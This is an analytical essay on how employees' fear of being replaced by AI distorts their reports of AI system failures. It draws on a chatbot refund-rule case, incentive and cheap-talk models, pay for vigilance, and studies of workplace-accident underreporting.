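# How Fear of Losing One's Job to AI Distorts Frontline Reports of AI Failures

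## What a report of an AI failure is, and where fear can change it

Organisations that use AI systems depend on their employees to report the systems' failures. A call-centre agent or claims clerk sees an AI system's output first and is often the only person who sees it. Many of these frontline workers, who use, check or work beside an AI system in daily operations, also think they may lose their job to it. That belief gives them reasons to keep quiet about its failures and to complain of failures that never happened. Researchers have long studied how people report accidents, medical errors and misconduct, but almost nobody has measured how much fear of replacement changes reports about AI.

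An AI failure is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong, unsafe or unfit for the task, whether or not harm follows. For example, a customer who has flown to a funeral calls an airline to ask for the reduced bereavement fare. The AI assistant on the call-centre agent's screen drafts a reply saying the customer can claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, and the agent reads it out. The airline does not give this discount after travel. To fix the problem, the airline needs someone to notice the error, trace it to the assistant and report it, and then someone with power over the assistant to act. If the agent had caught the error before speaking, it would have been a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The airline would have needed the report just as much, because the next agent may not catch the error.

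The wrong rule comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in which a chatbot on the airline's website gave the rule directly to a customer in November 2022. Jake Moffatt relied on it to book two flights, applied for the discount within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee conceded that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. Such bills are no longer unusual. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers holding businesses responsible for policies that their chatbots made up. But a call-centre agent is in a different position at every step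 from Moffatt, who was a customer with money to gain from complaining and no job to lose.

### From the failure to the repair

The assistant's errors depend mostly on its makers and the airline's data, but workers can also contribute to them. An agent who types half a question will get more wrong answers. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees admitted deliberately producing low-output work to make AI look less effective. If a worker provokes a failure and then reports it, the report is accurate, so comparing it with the output will reveal nothing wrong.

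To notice the error, the agent must know the refund rule or look it up mid-call. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, so much of it could still go unchecked. The respondents were also members of the general public, not workers with callers waiting.

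How an employer presents the system also seems to matter. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave managers documents containing errors. They told each manager that the documents were written by an AI tool, a human colleague or an "AI employee" named Alex-3. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose own firms already listed AI agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label cut checking by 16% compared with the "AI tool" label. This subgroup result deserves some caution, and the experiment did not test the effect of fear.

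Fear could make an agent either better or worse at detecting the assistant's errors. An agent who hopes the assistant will fail may check every line, while one who has given up on the job may check nothing. *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* (Li and Sun, 2026) surveyed 369 employees of manufacturing firms and found that those who saw AI as an obstacle to their careers adapted worse to changes in their work, while those who saw it as an opportunity adapted better. This is consistent with the example of the agent who has given up, but adapting to change is quite different from catching errors.

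If the agent does learn of the error, because the customer rings back angry, the agent must decide whose error it was. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) studied 114 trainees at Nashville's emergency communications centre over 1,120 sessions with an AI system that plays emergency callers and then grades the trainee. Of the error reports that trainees filed, 28.24% blamed the system for mistakes that recordings and logs showed were the trainee's own. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but on the recording the trainee asks for the address, hears it, and moves on without confirming the spelling or the cross-streets. Trainees blamed the system more often in harder scenarios.

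Chen and Ma attribute this to the stress of being evaluated. They did not study fear of replacement, so their figure applies here only by analogy. An agent who fears the assistant also has a reason to prefer the explanation that the machine was at fault. In BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the "AI employee" label shifted blame toward the AI, lowering the individual's share of accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raising the AI's share by 8. Agents can also wrongly blame themselves. An agent who assumes that they misread the screen will apologise to the customer without identifying the assistant's failure.

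The agent then has to decide whether to tell anyone. In a call centre, reporting that the assistant shows the wrong refund rule usually also means admitting to having read it to a customer. The supervisor learns that the agent relies on the assistant, did not check the rule and perhaps does not know it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people competing for contract extensions on an online labour marketplace relied less on AI when a human-resources evaluator could see them do it, because they feared it would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement. *Why Hide AI Use?* uses the term "AI disclosure silence" for concealing the part AI played in one's work, which it distinguishes from withholding a concern. An agent who says nothing about the refund rule may be doing both. Concealing AI use seems to be common. UNLEASH (2026) cites a 2025 survey by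 KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI and 56% had made mistakes because of it.

All of that is ordinary fear of blame, which would exist even if no one's job were at risk. Fear of replacement gives agents further reasons to stay silent. A report helps the airline fix the assistant, and with a better assistant the airline may need fewer agents. The report may also mark the agent as hostile to the technology; HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* relays a warning that pressure to embrace AI could keep people from speaking up for this reason. But fear of replacement also gives agents a reason to report more, because a long record of failures is an argument for keeping people on the phones. The same fear can therefore produce underreporting, where workers leave noticed failures unreported or play them down,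 and overreporting, where they report failures that did not occur or exaggerate their number or severity.

Workers often leave AI failures unreported for reasons other than fear. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company's call centre. The agents retyped phone numbers that the assistant had delivered in pieces, corrected the addresses it had filled in, and ignored its emotion labels, which classed a normal speaking volume as a bad attitude. Unless the software logs such edits, its developers learn nothing from them. Effort and cost also matter. In Wiles's experiment, 98% of the control group asked for an extra review of the documents when it was free, and 45% did when it was costly.

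Last, someone has to act on the report. In Nashville, quality-assurance staff compare each report with the recordings before developers see it, and critical problems go into a weekly round of patches. Even when an agent reports a failure accurately, a manager who knows that the agents are worried about their jobs may dismiss the report as self-serving. Agents who see that happen have less reason to report the next failure. The feedback loop can therefore weaken either because agents stop reporting failures or because managers stop acting on the reports.

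### Fear of losing the job, and losing it

Displacement fear is a worker's belief that AI is likely to eliminate or devalue their job, whether or not it will. It is one form of job insecurity, which Shoss (2017), in *Job Insecurity*, describes as a threat to the continuity and stability of a person's current employment. Other forms can come from a recession or a merger, and the cause matters a good deal for reports about AI. Workers who fear a recession want to look useful and may avoid any kind of trouble, but those who fear being replaced by an AI assistant also have a stake in how well it performs, which is what they are reporting on.

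Researchers can define the two separately more easily than they can measure them separately. Li and Sun describe a widely used four-item scale, based on earlier work on job insecurity, with statements such as "I think my job could be replaced by AI". *Profiles of job satisfaction among industrial workers* uses separate questions for the fear that AI will replace a job and the fear that AI will transform it. But in *Latent profile analysis of AI anxiety among medical imaging students*, anxiety about AI and anxiety about future employment correlated at 0.79, and the two measures failed a standard test of whether they capture different things. A researcher who finds that people with more "fear of AI" are more often silent may therefore be seeing an effect of general job insecurity.

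Actual job loss is a third matter, and so far it has been lower than expected. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce head count at their organisations within a year. A year later, 14% reported a reduction, and 39% expected one in the following year. Still, Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 job cuts that US employers announced in November 2026. The employers attributed 28% of these, or roughly 21,000, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

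Workers' belief that AI will take their jobs distorts their reports, whether or not the belief is true. An airline agent who fears losing a safe job may shade what they report, but an agent who doesn't know the airline will dismiss them next month will not. The belief is fairly common. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers voiced concern that AI would replace their job.

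### Counting the reports

Suppose that the manager of the call centre sees only the number of reports each month. That number is a sum of true and false reports:

reports = N·f·d·r + N·(1 − f)·m

Here N is the number of outputs, and the failure rate f is the share of outputs that are failures. The detection rate d is the share of failures that workers notice, and the reporting rate r is the share of noticed failures that they report. The false-report rate m is the share of sound outputs that they report as failures. Misplaced blame needs no separate term, because an agent who mistakes the assistant's failure for their own lowers r, and one who blames the assistant for their own error raises m.

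Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 answers in a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. With d = 0.5, the agents notice 100 of these failures, and with r = 0.6, they report 60. If they also report 0.1% of the 9,800 correct answers, the manager receives about 10 false reports, for a total of about 70. Now suppose fear changes the agents' behaviour but the assistant stays the same.

| | r | m | True reports | False reports | Total | Share true |
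|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.1% | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| Noticed failures go unreported | 0.3 | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| The same, with more false reports | 0.3 | 0.5% | 30 | 49 | 79 | 38% |

When r halves, the total drops from 70 to 40. A manager who assumes that the agents report as they always did will conclude that the failure rate has fallen from 2% to about 1%. When m then rises to 0.5%, the total climbs back to 79, and the month looks much like the first one, perhaps slightly worse. But the agents now report 15% of all failures, down from 30%, and most of their reports are false. Underreporting and overreporting roughly cancel in the total, which is no longer a useful measure of failures. Different agents could be responsible for each, for example if half stopped reporting while a few angry ones complained about everything.

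Small changes in m, the share of sound answers reported as failures, have a large effect on the number of reports because sound answers outnumber failures by 49 to 1. In this example, raising m by a tenth of a percentage point adds about as many reports as raising r, the share of real failures that get reported, by five percentage points. As the assistant improves, sound answers outnumber failures by even more, and false reports make up a larger share of the total even if nobody's honesty changes.

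The rates in the example are invented, and for most workplaces nobody knows the real ones. For comparison, 28% of reports in Nashville were misattributed, so the true share there was at most about 72%, though displacement fear was not the suspected cause. An employer cannot work out d, r and m from the count alone and has to find them some other way, for instance by placing known errors among real outputs and seeing how many get reported.

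How much harm the distortion does depends on how the airline uses the reports. The airline needs only one true report with a screenshot to repair the refund rule, so the main danger is that nobody reports the failure. False reports mostly waste the time of whoever checks them. The checker opens about 1.2 reports for each real failure in the first row of the table, and about 2.6 in the last. Retraining is more sensitive to false reports. If developers use unchecked reports as examples of what the assistant should stop doing, then in the last row 62% of the examples teach it to abandon correct answers. Chen and Ma make a similar point about Nashville, where developers who took every complaint at face value would have loosened the grading of protocols that the trainees had in fact broken.

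A decision to roll the assistant back to an earlier version is likely to depend on the total number of reports. With a threshold of 60 reports a month, the airline would roll back in the first and third cases but not in the second, even though the assistant is the same in all three. Where the law requires the airline to notify a regulator, the severity of a single failure may matter more than the total, and an agent can make a failure sound more or less serious without inventing anything.

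## What models of incentives predict

The closest economic model of the airline agent's choice is about injuries at work. *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) describes a worker deciding whether to tell the firm about their accident. Reporting it makes the work safer, but it also makes the worker the first to be dismissed if the firm has to cut staff.

### An injured worker's choice

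The model follows a firm with two workers over two periods. In the paper's example, a nurse hurts her back while helping a patient out of bed. Unlike the hospital, she now knows the probability q that she will have a similar accident in the next period. This probability is high if lifting strains her back, and low if she had already hurt it at home the day before. If she reports the accident, the hospital pays for prevention, perhaps by having a colleague help her lift, and her risk falls from q to q′.

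Then, with probability δ, demand falls and the hospital has to dismiss one of its two nurses. A nurse who is the only one to report an accident loses her job, because the hospital expects fewer accidents from her colleague. If both reported or neither did, the hospital picks at random. Reporting therefore raises a nurse's chance of dismissal from δ/2 to δ when her colleague has nothing to report.

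Let w be her wage, b the lower value she can expect from unemployment, and α the harm that another accident would do her. If she reports, her expected payoff is

δb + (1 − δ)(w − q′α)

and if she stays silent it is

½δb + (1 − ½δ)(w − qα)

She reports if reporting pays more, which simplifies to

½δq + (1 − δ)(q − q′) > ½δ(w − b)/α

The right-hand side is the worker's expected loss from reporting, an extra δ/2 chance of losing w − b, relative to the harm of an accident. The left-hand side is her gain, which comes mostly from the fall in risk, q − q′, and she benefits from that fall only if she keeps the job. The term ½δq is included because losing the job also removes her risk of being hurt doing it.

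Suppose prevention halves the risk, so that q′ = q/2. The terms in δ on the left then cancel, and she reports only if

q > δ(w − b)/α

If her loss from dismissal, w − b, is 0.8 times the harm α from another accident, and q is 0.3, she reports as long as δ is below 0.375. Above that she keeps quiet, even though the lifting is just as dangerous. If α were twice as large, (w − b)/α would be 0.4 and she would report as long as δ was below 0.75. The model therefore predicts that fear has less effect on reports of serious accidents, because the worker gains more from preventing the next one. The Austrian accident records in the same paper fit this prediction.

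Boone and colleagues also find "over-reporting" in their model, by which they mean true reports that lead to wasteful prevention. Nobody invents an accident, because they assume that the firm can verify any accident it hears of. When δ is close to zero, a nurse risks almost nothing by reporting, so even one who knows that her accident was a fluke will report it and get help with lifting that she doesn't need. Suppose an accident harms the hospital as much as the nurse, and prevention costs 0.3 times that harm. Prevention is then worth its cost to them jointly only if q is above 0.3. With the numbers above, exactly the nurses with q above 0.3 report when δ is 0.375. If nurses are less afraid, some of their reports lead to wasteful prevention, and if they are more afraid, the hospital never hears of some risks that it ought to fix. In an earlier model, from *Cyclical fluctuations in workplace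 accidents* (Boone and van Ours, 2003), a report brings the worker compensation instead of prevention, and only underreporting can occur.

More fear of losing a job does not always lead to more silence. Radulescu and Robson, in *Does Strict Employment Protection Legislation Influence the Rate of Workplace Accidents?*, point out that a worker keeps quiet to protect the future value of the job. If a government weakens job protection for everyone, the job is worth less to keep, and the worker may prefer to report now and take the compensation. Their data from 16 OECD countries support this, since weaker protection for permanent staff went with more reported accidents. In their model, protection aimed specifically at people who report encourages reporting. An agent who is sure that the whole call centre will close in June similarly has little to lose by speaking up. If this is right, silence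 should be most common among workers who expect cuts but think they might escape them.

### When the report is about an AI system

Boone and colleagues did not write about AI. The extension that follows is not theirs, and nobody has tested it.

For the airline agent, q is the chance of meeting the wrong refund rule again, and α is the harm to the agent if that happens, perhaps ten minutes with an angry caller. The customer and the airline bear most of the harm, so the reassuring result about grave accidents may not apply. A failure that costs a stranger thousands of dollars may barely affect the agent. α is then small, and a little fear is enough to keep the agent silent. The result should apply better to a warehouse worker who has to stand next to a robot that swings too close.

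The nurse's report affects only who loses a job if cuts come, while a report about an AI system might also affect whether they come. Workers who worry about looking incompetent or resistant to the technology, or about improving their replacement, have reason to keep quiet, and workers who hope to slow the system's rollout have reason to complain.

The worry about image has some support. *From Tool to Agent (2026)* reports interviews with managers and workers whose tasks an AI system coordinates. One manager complained that when people ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else." Managers saw the disruption to the wider workflow, while workers lower down saw mainly their own assignments. Ignoring a system is different from reporting that it failed, but a manager who is used to workers ignoring it may well hear a failure report as an excuse for doing so.

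But a report can also make a worker look good. Some workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* avoided relying on AI in front of an evaluator, even though this lowered their performance. If relying on AI looks weak, workers may be able to impress an evaluator by catching its mistakes. Timing probably matters, since a customer service agent who spots the wrong refund rule before repeating it to a customer can report the AI's error without admitting one of their own.

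Economists have paid more attention to the fear of improving one's replacement. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*, describes a model by Joshua Gans and Peter Landry in which an employer needs a worker's cooperation to train an AI system, and successful training ends the worker's job. Cullen, Li and Li also model workers who withhold knowledge. Carmichael and MacLeod, in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, explain an older version of the problem, in which workers who earn a fixed amount per piece hide good ideas because the firm cuts the rate when they start to earn too much. They show that competition makes this outcome inevitable, although firms that face less competition can sometimes win cooperation, and find support for this in the history of English cotton spinning.

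These theories are about workers who contribute knowledge, and a bug report is a small contribution. It is also unclear whether the fear would silence an individual. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who oversee AI systems turn their know-how into the data that trains their replacements. These experts act rationally, and they do not withhold what they know. One possible reason is that they are paid for the oversight now, while the loss comes later and falls largely on other people. Likewise, in a call centre with 100 agents, an agent who reports the refund rule bears about a hundredth of whatever damage a better assistant does to the agents' jobs. The pressure to keep quiet might then come mostly from colleagues.

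### Named, anonymous and collective reports

Suppose that an agent values getting the rule fixed at two days' pay, because it means fewer angry callers. Being marked as a troublemaker is as bad as losing one day's pay in ordinary times and five when job cuts are coming. Helping to improve the assistant is as bad as losing three days' pay, while helping to delay its rollout is worth four. These made-up numbers help to show how the reporting channel can matter.

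| | Report of a real failure | Complaint about a sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named, no fear of replacement | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 |
| Named, fear of replacement | 2 + 4 − 5 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Anonymous, fear of replacement | 2 + 4 − 3 = +3 | +4 |

Without fear, the agent reports only real failures. A fearful agent reports nothing through a named channel, but has reason to report both real and false failures through an anonymous one, which removes the risk of being marked. The false complaint is more attractive to the agent because it gives the developers nothing to repair. It might still be rare, since the table leaves out any dislike of lying. An agent who would give up more than four days' pay to avoid telling a lie will not make the false complaint.

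A collective channel, such as a union, should also lean towards complaint. The delay is worth four days' pay to every agent in the call centre, but an agent who complains alone takes all the risk of being marked. If all 100 agents complain together, they gain 400 days' pay in total from the delay, and nobody stands out. Similarly, in the injury model, neither nurse stands out if both report an accident, so the hospital picks at random, as it would have done if neither had reported one.

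The union also has to weigh the delay its reports may cause against the help they give developers. A precise report with a screenshot helps developers repair the assistant, while a general complaint that the assistant is unreliable can slow the rollout without helping anyone improve it. Workers who fear replacement may therefore make their complaints vaguer, as well as complaining more or less often. An employer could check its records for this, for example by counting how many reports include the output they complain about.

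### Do the reports change anything?

These predictions assume that someone acts on the reports. If nobody does, a report won't lead developers to fix the assistant or management to delay it, so the agent has neither outcome to fear or hope for. The agent then stays silent if reports are named, because reporting still carries the risk of being singled out, and has hardly any reason to report even if they are anonymous.

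Direct evidence is lacking on whether workers expect employers to act on reports of AI failures. The National CIO Review's *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support Declines* cites the American Job Quality Study's finding that many US employees have less influence than they want over how their employers adopt technology. The workers in *From Tool to Agent* had little authority to change the system that directed them. These findings suggest that many workers expect little to come of a report, but fixing an error is a smaller request than a say in how technology is adopted.

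Complaints can work when workers make them together. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI then it backtracked*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that members called this "an outright lie" and said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts. A spokesperson conceded that the bank's error "meant the roles were not redundant", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

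The members had an interest in saying that the bot had not done their work for them. Their complaint could still be true, and the bank ended up agreeing that it still needed them. But they were disputing the number of calls, which a bank can count, not the quality of the bot's answers. We also can't tell from this case how many of them would have said the same thing alone and under their own names.

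The other premise is that repairs speed up replacement. A single repair seems unlikely to do so. Correcting the assistant's mistake about bereavement fares will not make the airline's agents redundant, though a thousand such corrections might. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and Gans and Landry assume, without testing it, that training succeeds in replacing the worker.

A better assistant could also devalue the job without eliminating it. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an AI system that makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In the model, some firms give up on careful work and replace well-paid jobs that require judgement with narrower, worse-paid ones. When adoption needs the workers' cooperation, workers resist most where they would lose most of the extra pay that good jobs carry. On this account, an experienced agent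 on a good salary has more reason to hold back a useful report than a temp on the minimum wage.

In most of its surveys from 2023 to 2026, Gallup found that US workers who use AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to report acute concern about displacement. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. The people who see the most AI output, and so have the most failures to report, are therefore also the most likely to fear losing their jobs to it. Still, with a gap of that size, most frequent users are not acutely concerned unless the overall rate is very high.

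### How much a manager can learn from a worker with a stake

So far the manager has believed whatever the agent reported. But a manager who knows that agents fear losing their jobs to the assistant will allow for that fear when reading their reports. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study the general case, in which one person knows something and sends a message about it to another, who then acts. Both know that they want somewhat different actions. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself hurt the sender and the receiver cannot check it.

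Suppose that failures range in severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that agents want the manager to treat each failure as 10 points worse than it is. If the manager took reports at face value, an agent who saw a failure of 40 would call it 50. A manager who expects this subtracts 10, so the agent says 60, and so on. Crawford and Sobel prove that agents can credibly report only ranges, not exact figures. The formula for this case in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT (Wolitzky 2024), makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 40 points. The ranges that fit are 0 to 30 and 30 to 100.

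Agents can then credibly convey only whether a failure is "below 30" or "above 30". A manager who hears "above 30" will respond as if the failure were a 65, the middle of the range. An agent with a true 95 can't get a stronger response by choosing different words, since an agent with a 35 would use them too. If the bias grows to 25 points, the lower range disappears and the manager learns nothing from any report. The same happens if agents want the assistant withdrawn whatever it does. Exaggeration by some agents, or just the suspicion of it, can thus cause a manager to dismiss true reports by others.

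This is the opposite extreme from the injury model, where workers could hide an accident but not invent one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two assumptions as ends of a continuum. Reports of AI failures fall at different points along it. The report of the wrong refund rule, with a screenshot and a link to the airline's policy, is close to the verifiable end, so the agent's motives hardly matter. A complaint that the assistant "keeps confusing people" is close to cheap talk. Fear may encourage this kind of vagueness, which makes a report easy to dismiss.

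Biased agents can still be informative about some things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer learns nothing from a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, agents who would exaggerate how often the assistant fails might be honest about whether it does worse on refunds or on baggage. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference about which good to sell could determine the seller's answer. An agent whose own job is to handle refunds would prefer to say that the assistant does worse on refunds.

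Asking several agents is only a limited safeguard. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two senders tell the truth because the receiver responds to conflicting messages with an action they both dislike. Agents who sit next to each other can avoid that punishment by agreeing on what to say. A manager would learn more from someone with a different stake, such as a customer.

### The rising price of vigilance

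Agents can only report failures that they notice, and checking takes effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI improves, because when errors are rare, people must review a lot of correct output to find one. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking one of the assistant's replies takes effort the agent values at 10 cents and always catches an error, and that the airline pays a bonus R for every correct reply. An agent who checks nets R minus 10 cents per reply. If 2% of the replies are wrong, an agent who passes everything on unchecked still earns the bonus 98% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only if 0.02 × R is at least 10 cents, so R must be at least $5 per reply. The minimum bonus rises to $10 at an error rate of 1%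 and to $100 at 0.1%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the necessary payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. This holds for any scheme that pays only according to how many final outputs are correct, including spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target. With a fixed bonus per correct output, the payment grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate.

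There is some evidence for the behaviour behind the paradox. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI system showed them a confident prediction. They conclude that it is best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. In Bastani and Cachon's model, oversight likewise costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. The model also implies that an employer may sensibly choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

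The airline could instead pay agents for each real error they find. By the same arithmetic, its average cost would still be 10 cents a reply, but the reward for each error would have to be $5 at an error rate of 2% and $100 at 0.1%. Rewards that large would also give agents a reason to provoke or invent failures, especially if they already want the assistant gone.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers place known errors, called seeded failures, among the real outputs and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 2% of replies contain a seeded failure and the bonus is $5, the agent gains an expected 10 cents from checking each reply, however good the assistant has become. The airline pays at most 10 cents per reply on average. The scheme depends on agents being unable to tell seeded failures from real ones. Employers can create seeded failures by altering AI outputs or reusing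 mistakes that workers have already corrected.

Neither Bastani and Cachon nor Yin and colleagues consider a worker who cares whether the AI succeeds. An agent who hopes to find the assistant's mistakes may check its replies even without a bonus. But the same agent can notice the wrong refund rule, give the caller the right one, and collect the bonus for a correct answer without telling anyone about the mistake. Agents at the Chinese power company quietly corrected wrong addresses in much the same way. Paying for vigilance can therefore raise the share of failures that workers notice without changing how fear affects the share they report.

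## Job insecurity and the reporting of workplace accidents

Nobody has measured how workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI changes the share of AI failures they report. But researchers have studied whether workers who might lose their jobs report their injuries, which is a close parallel.

This research began with the observation, which economists had made by 1938, that recorded accidents fall in recessions and rise in booms. Work may be more dangerous in a boom, because people hurry and firms hire novices. Or the danger may stay about the same, and workers may hide injuries when jobs are scarce. Recorded accidents would fall in a recession either way, so the count can't show which explanation is right.

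### Accidents that nobody can hide

Boone and van Ours looked at workplace deaths to test whether recessions make work safer or only make workers less likely to report injuries. A death can't be hidden the way a sprained wrist can, so deaths should fall along with reported injuries if work gets safer, and stay the same if only reporting changes.

South Korea shows why deaths are a useful benchmark. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* (Park and Yoon, 2021) reports that the country's rate of non-fatal injuries was a fifth of the average in 15 EU countries, while its rate of fatal injuries was five times the average. Korean workplaces are unlikely to be so much better at preventing injuries when they have so many more deaths. Part of the difference arises because Korean workers can claim compensation only for injuries that need at least four days of medical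 care, but underreporting probably explains some of it too.

Boone and van Ours used records from 17 OECD countries. Because definitions of an accident vary (Ireland counts only injuries that keep someone off work for at least four days, while Austria includes some that involve no lost working time), they looked at changes within each country. After allowing for national trends, they found that a 10% rise in the unemployment rate, for example from 10% to 11%, was associated with about 1.6% fewer non-fatal accidents. If overwork and inexperience were causing the extra accidents in booms, changes in working hours and employment should have made a difference, but neither had a significant effect. They conclude that the business cycle affects the reporting of accidents rather than workplace safety.

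The evidence from deaths is weaker than that conclusion suggests. For the same rise in unemployment, they estimate a 0.9% fall in deaths, more than half the fall in injuries. The fall in deaths is not statistically significant, but deaths are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. The data are also compatible with deaths falling as much as injuries, in which case recessions would simply make work safer.

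Radulescu and Robson found a much larger effect in 16 countries between 1985 and 2011. In their simplest regression, a 10% rise in the unemployment rate went with 5.6% fewer non-fatal accidents, and they found mostly no effect on deaths. That supports the idea that workers keep quiet, but the size of the effect is not well established, because two studies of similar data differ by a factor of three. They found a smaller link between weaker job protection and more reports. Over the whole period, the loosening of protection for permanent staff went with a rise of about 3.5% to 6.5% in non-fatal accidents.

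In *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety*, Palali and van Ours (2017) studied 15 EU countries from 1995 to 2012 and also found fewer reports of non-fatal accidents when unemployment was high. They compared commuting accidents with those at work in Italy and Spain, and concluded that people in temporary jobs probably underreport workplace accidents. Commuting accidents are a helpful comparison because road dangers depend little on the tasks employers give temporary staff.

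Underreporting can also change which accidents are recorded. In *Temporary Jobs and the Severity of Workplace Accidents*, Picchio and van Ours (2016) found that the recorded injuries of temporary workers in Italy were more often severe than those of permanent workers. If temporary workers report broken arms but not bruises, their average recorded injury will be more severe even if their work is no more dangerous. The difference remained after Picchio and van Ours corrected for underreporting, so temporary workers may really get the more dangerous tasks. Similarly, if agents who fear for their jobs stop reporting an AI assistant's small mistakes, the average reported failure will become more serious, and a manager could think that the assistant is getting worse.

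### Dismissals and accident reports in Austria

National averages can't show whether a person who reports an accident is more likely to lose their job. Boone and colleagues matched Austrian accident-insurance records to the employment histories of 205,170 men for 2000 to 2006. The men were aged 25 to 49 and did manual work at manufacturing firms that averaged at least 100 employees. Almost a third reported an accident during those seven years.

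In an average month, 0.75% of the men lost their jobs. The monthly risk was 0.15 percentage points higher for those who had reported an accident in the previous year. Over twelve months, this would raise the chance of dismissal from about 8.6% to 10.3%. Workers therefore seem to have some reason to worry about reporting an accident.

It is less clear that reporting an accident causes the job loss. The comparison group consists mostly of men who had no accident, not men who had one and hid it. An employer may dismiss an injured man because he works more slowly afterwards, and men who had taken more sick leave also lost their jobs more often. If the effects of the injury lead to the dismissal, hiding the accident would protect him only if he could also hide those effects.

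Boone and colleagues measured the threat of dismissal by the share of its workforce that a firm had just let go, which averaged 1.3% a month. When that share rose by one standard deviation, to about 3.2%, workers were 2.1% less likely to report a moderate accident, meaning one that involved no hospital stay, disability pension or death. A firm that normally received 100 such reports would therefore receive about 98. The effect appeared only when the researchers compared the same workers or the same firms over time. They also could not tell whether workers were hiding injuries when jobs were at risk or reporting too many when jobs were safe.

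For severe accidents, they found no statistically significant effect. This fits their model, in which workers have more to gain from preventing a serious injury, but does not strongly support it, because the records contain only 3,908 severe accidents, compared with 60,172 moderate ones. The estimated fall in severe accidents is also about 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of 8% to a rise of 3%, so severe accidents may respond to dismissals as much as moderate ones do. If so, a simpler explanation would be that firms shedding staff have less work to do, and so have fewer accidents of every kind.

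Even if fear has no effect on reports of severe accidents, this may be because reporting them puts workers' jobs at less risk, rather than because workers value preventing the next one more, as the model proposes. Reporting a severe accident did not significantly raise the risk of dismissal. Boone and colleagues suggest that this is because Austrian law makes it hard to dismiss someone who has permanently lost at least half of their capacity to work.

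### Injuries missing from two Swedish registers

In Sweden, a workplace injury can appear in two separate registers. Employers must report injuries to a national register after hearing from the worker, and workers report directly to an insurance company's register through an online form. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, used the overlap between the registers to estimate how many injuries were in neither.

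Capture–recapture estimates the total number of injuries from the overlap between two registers. The national register contained 70,063 injuries from 2013, and 31,189 of these, or 44.5%, were also in the insurer's records. If the two registers are independent, the insurer should have received about 44.5% of all injuries. It received 44,075, which implies a total of about 99,000. The two registers together contained 82,949, so about 16% went unreported. But workers who are afraid to report may avoid both registers. This would make the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the method would miss some of the hidden injuries.

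Kreshpaj and colleagues scored how precarious each worker's employment was, based on its stability and the worker's income. They estimated these shares of injuries in neither register:

| Treatment | Precarious workers | Non-precarious workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 16.8% |
| Outpatient | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Hospital | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| All injuries | 22.6% | 15.0% |

Both groups reported serious injuries more often than minor ones, and the difference between them shrank from 8.8 percentage points for untreated injuries to 4.4 for hospital cases. But precarious workers failed to report hospital cases two and a half times as often as non-precarious workers. That estimate is uncertain because the registers contained only 115 such cases among precarious workers. Even so, it gives little reason to assume that insecurity stops mattering once an injury is serious.

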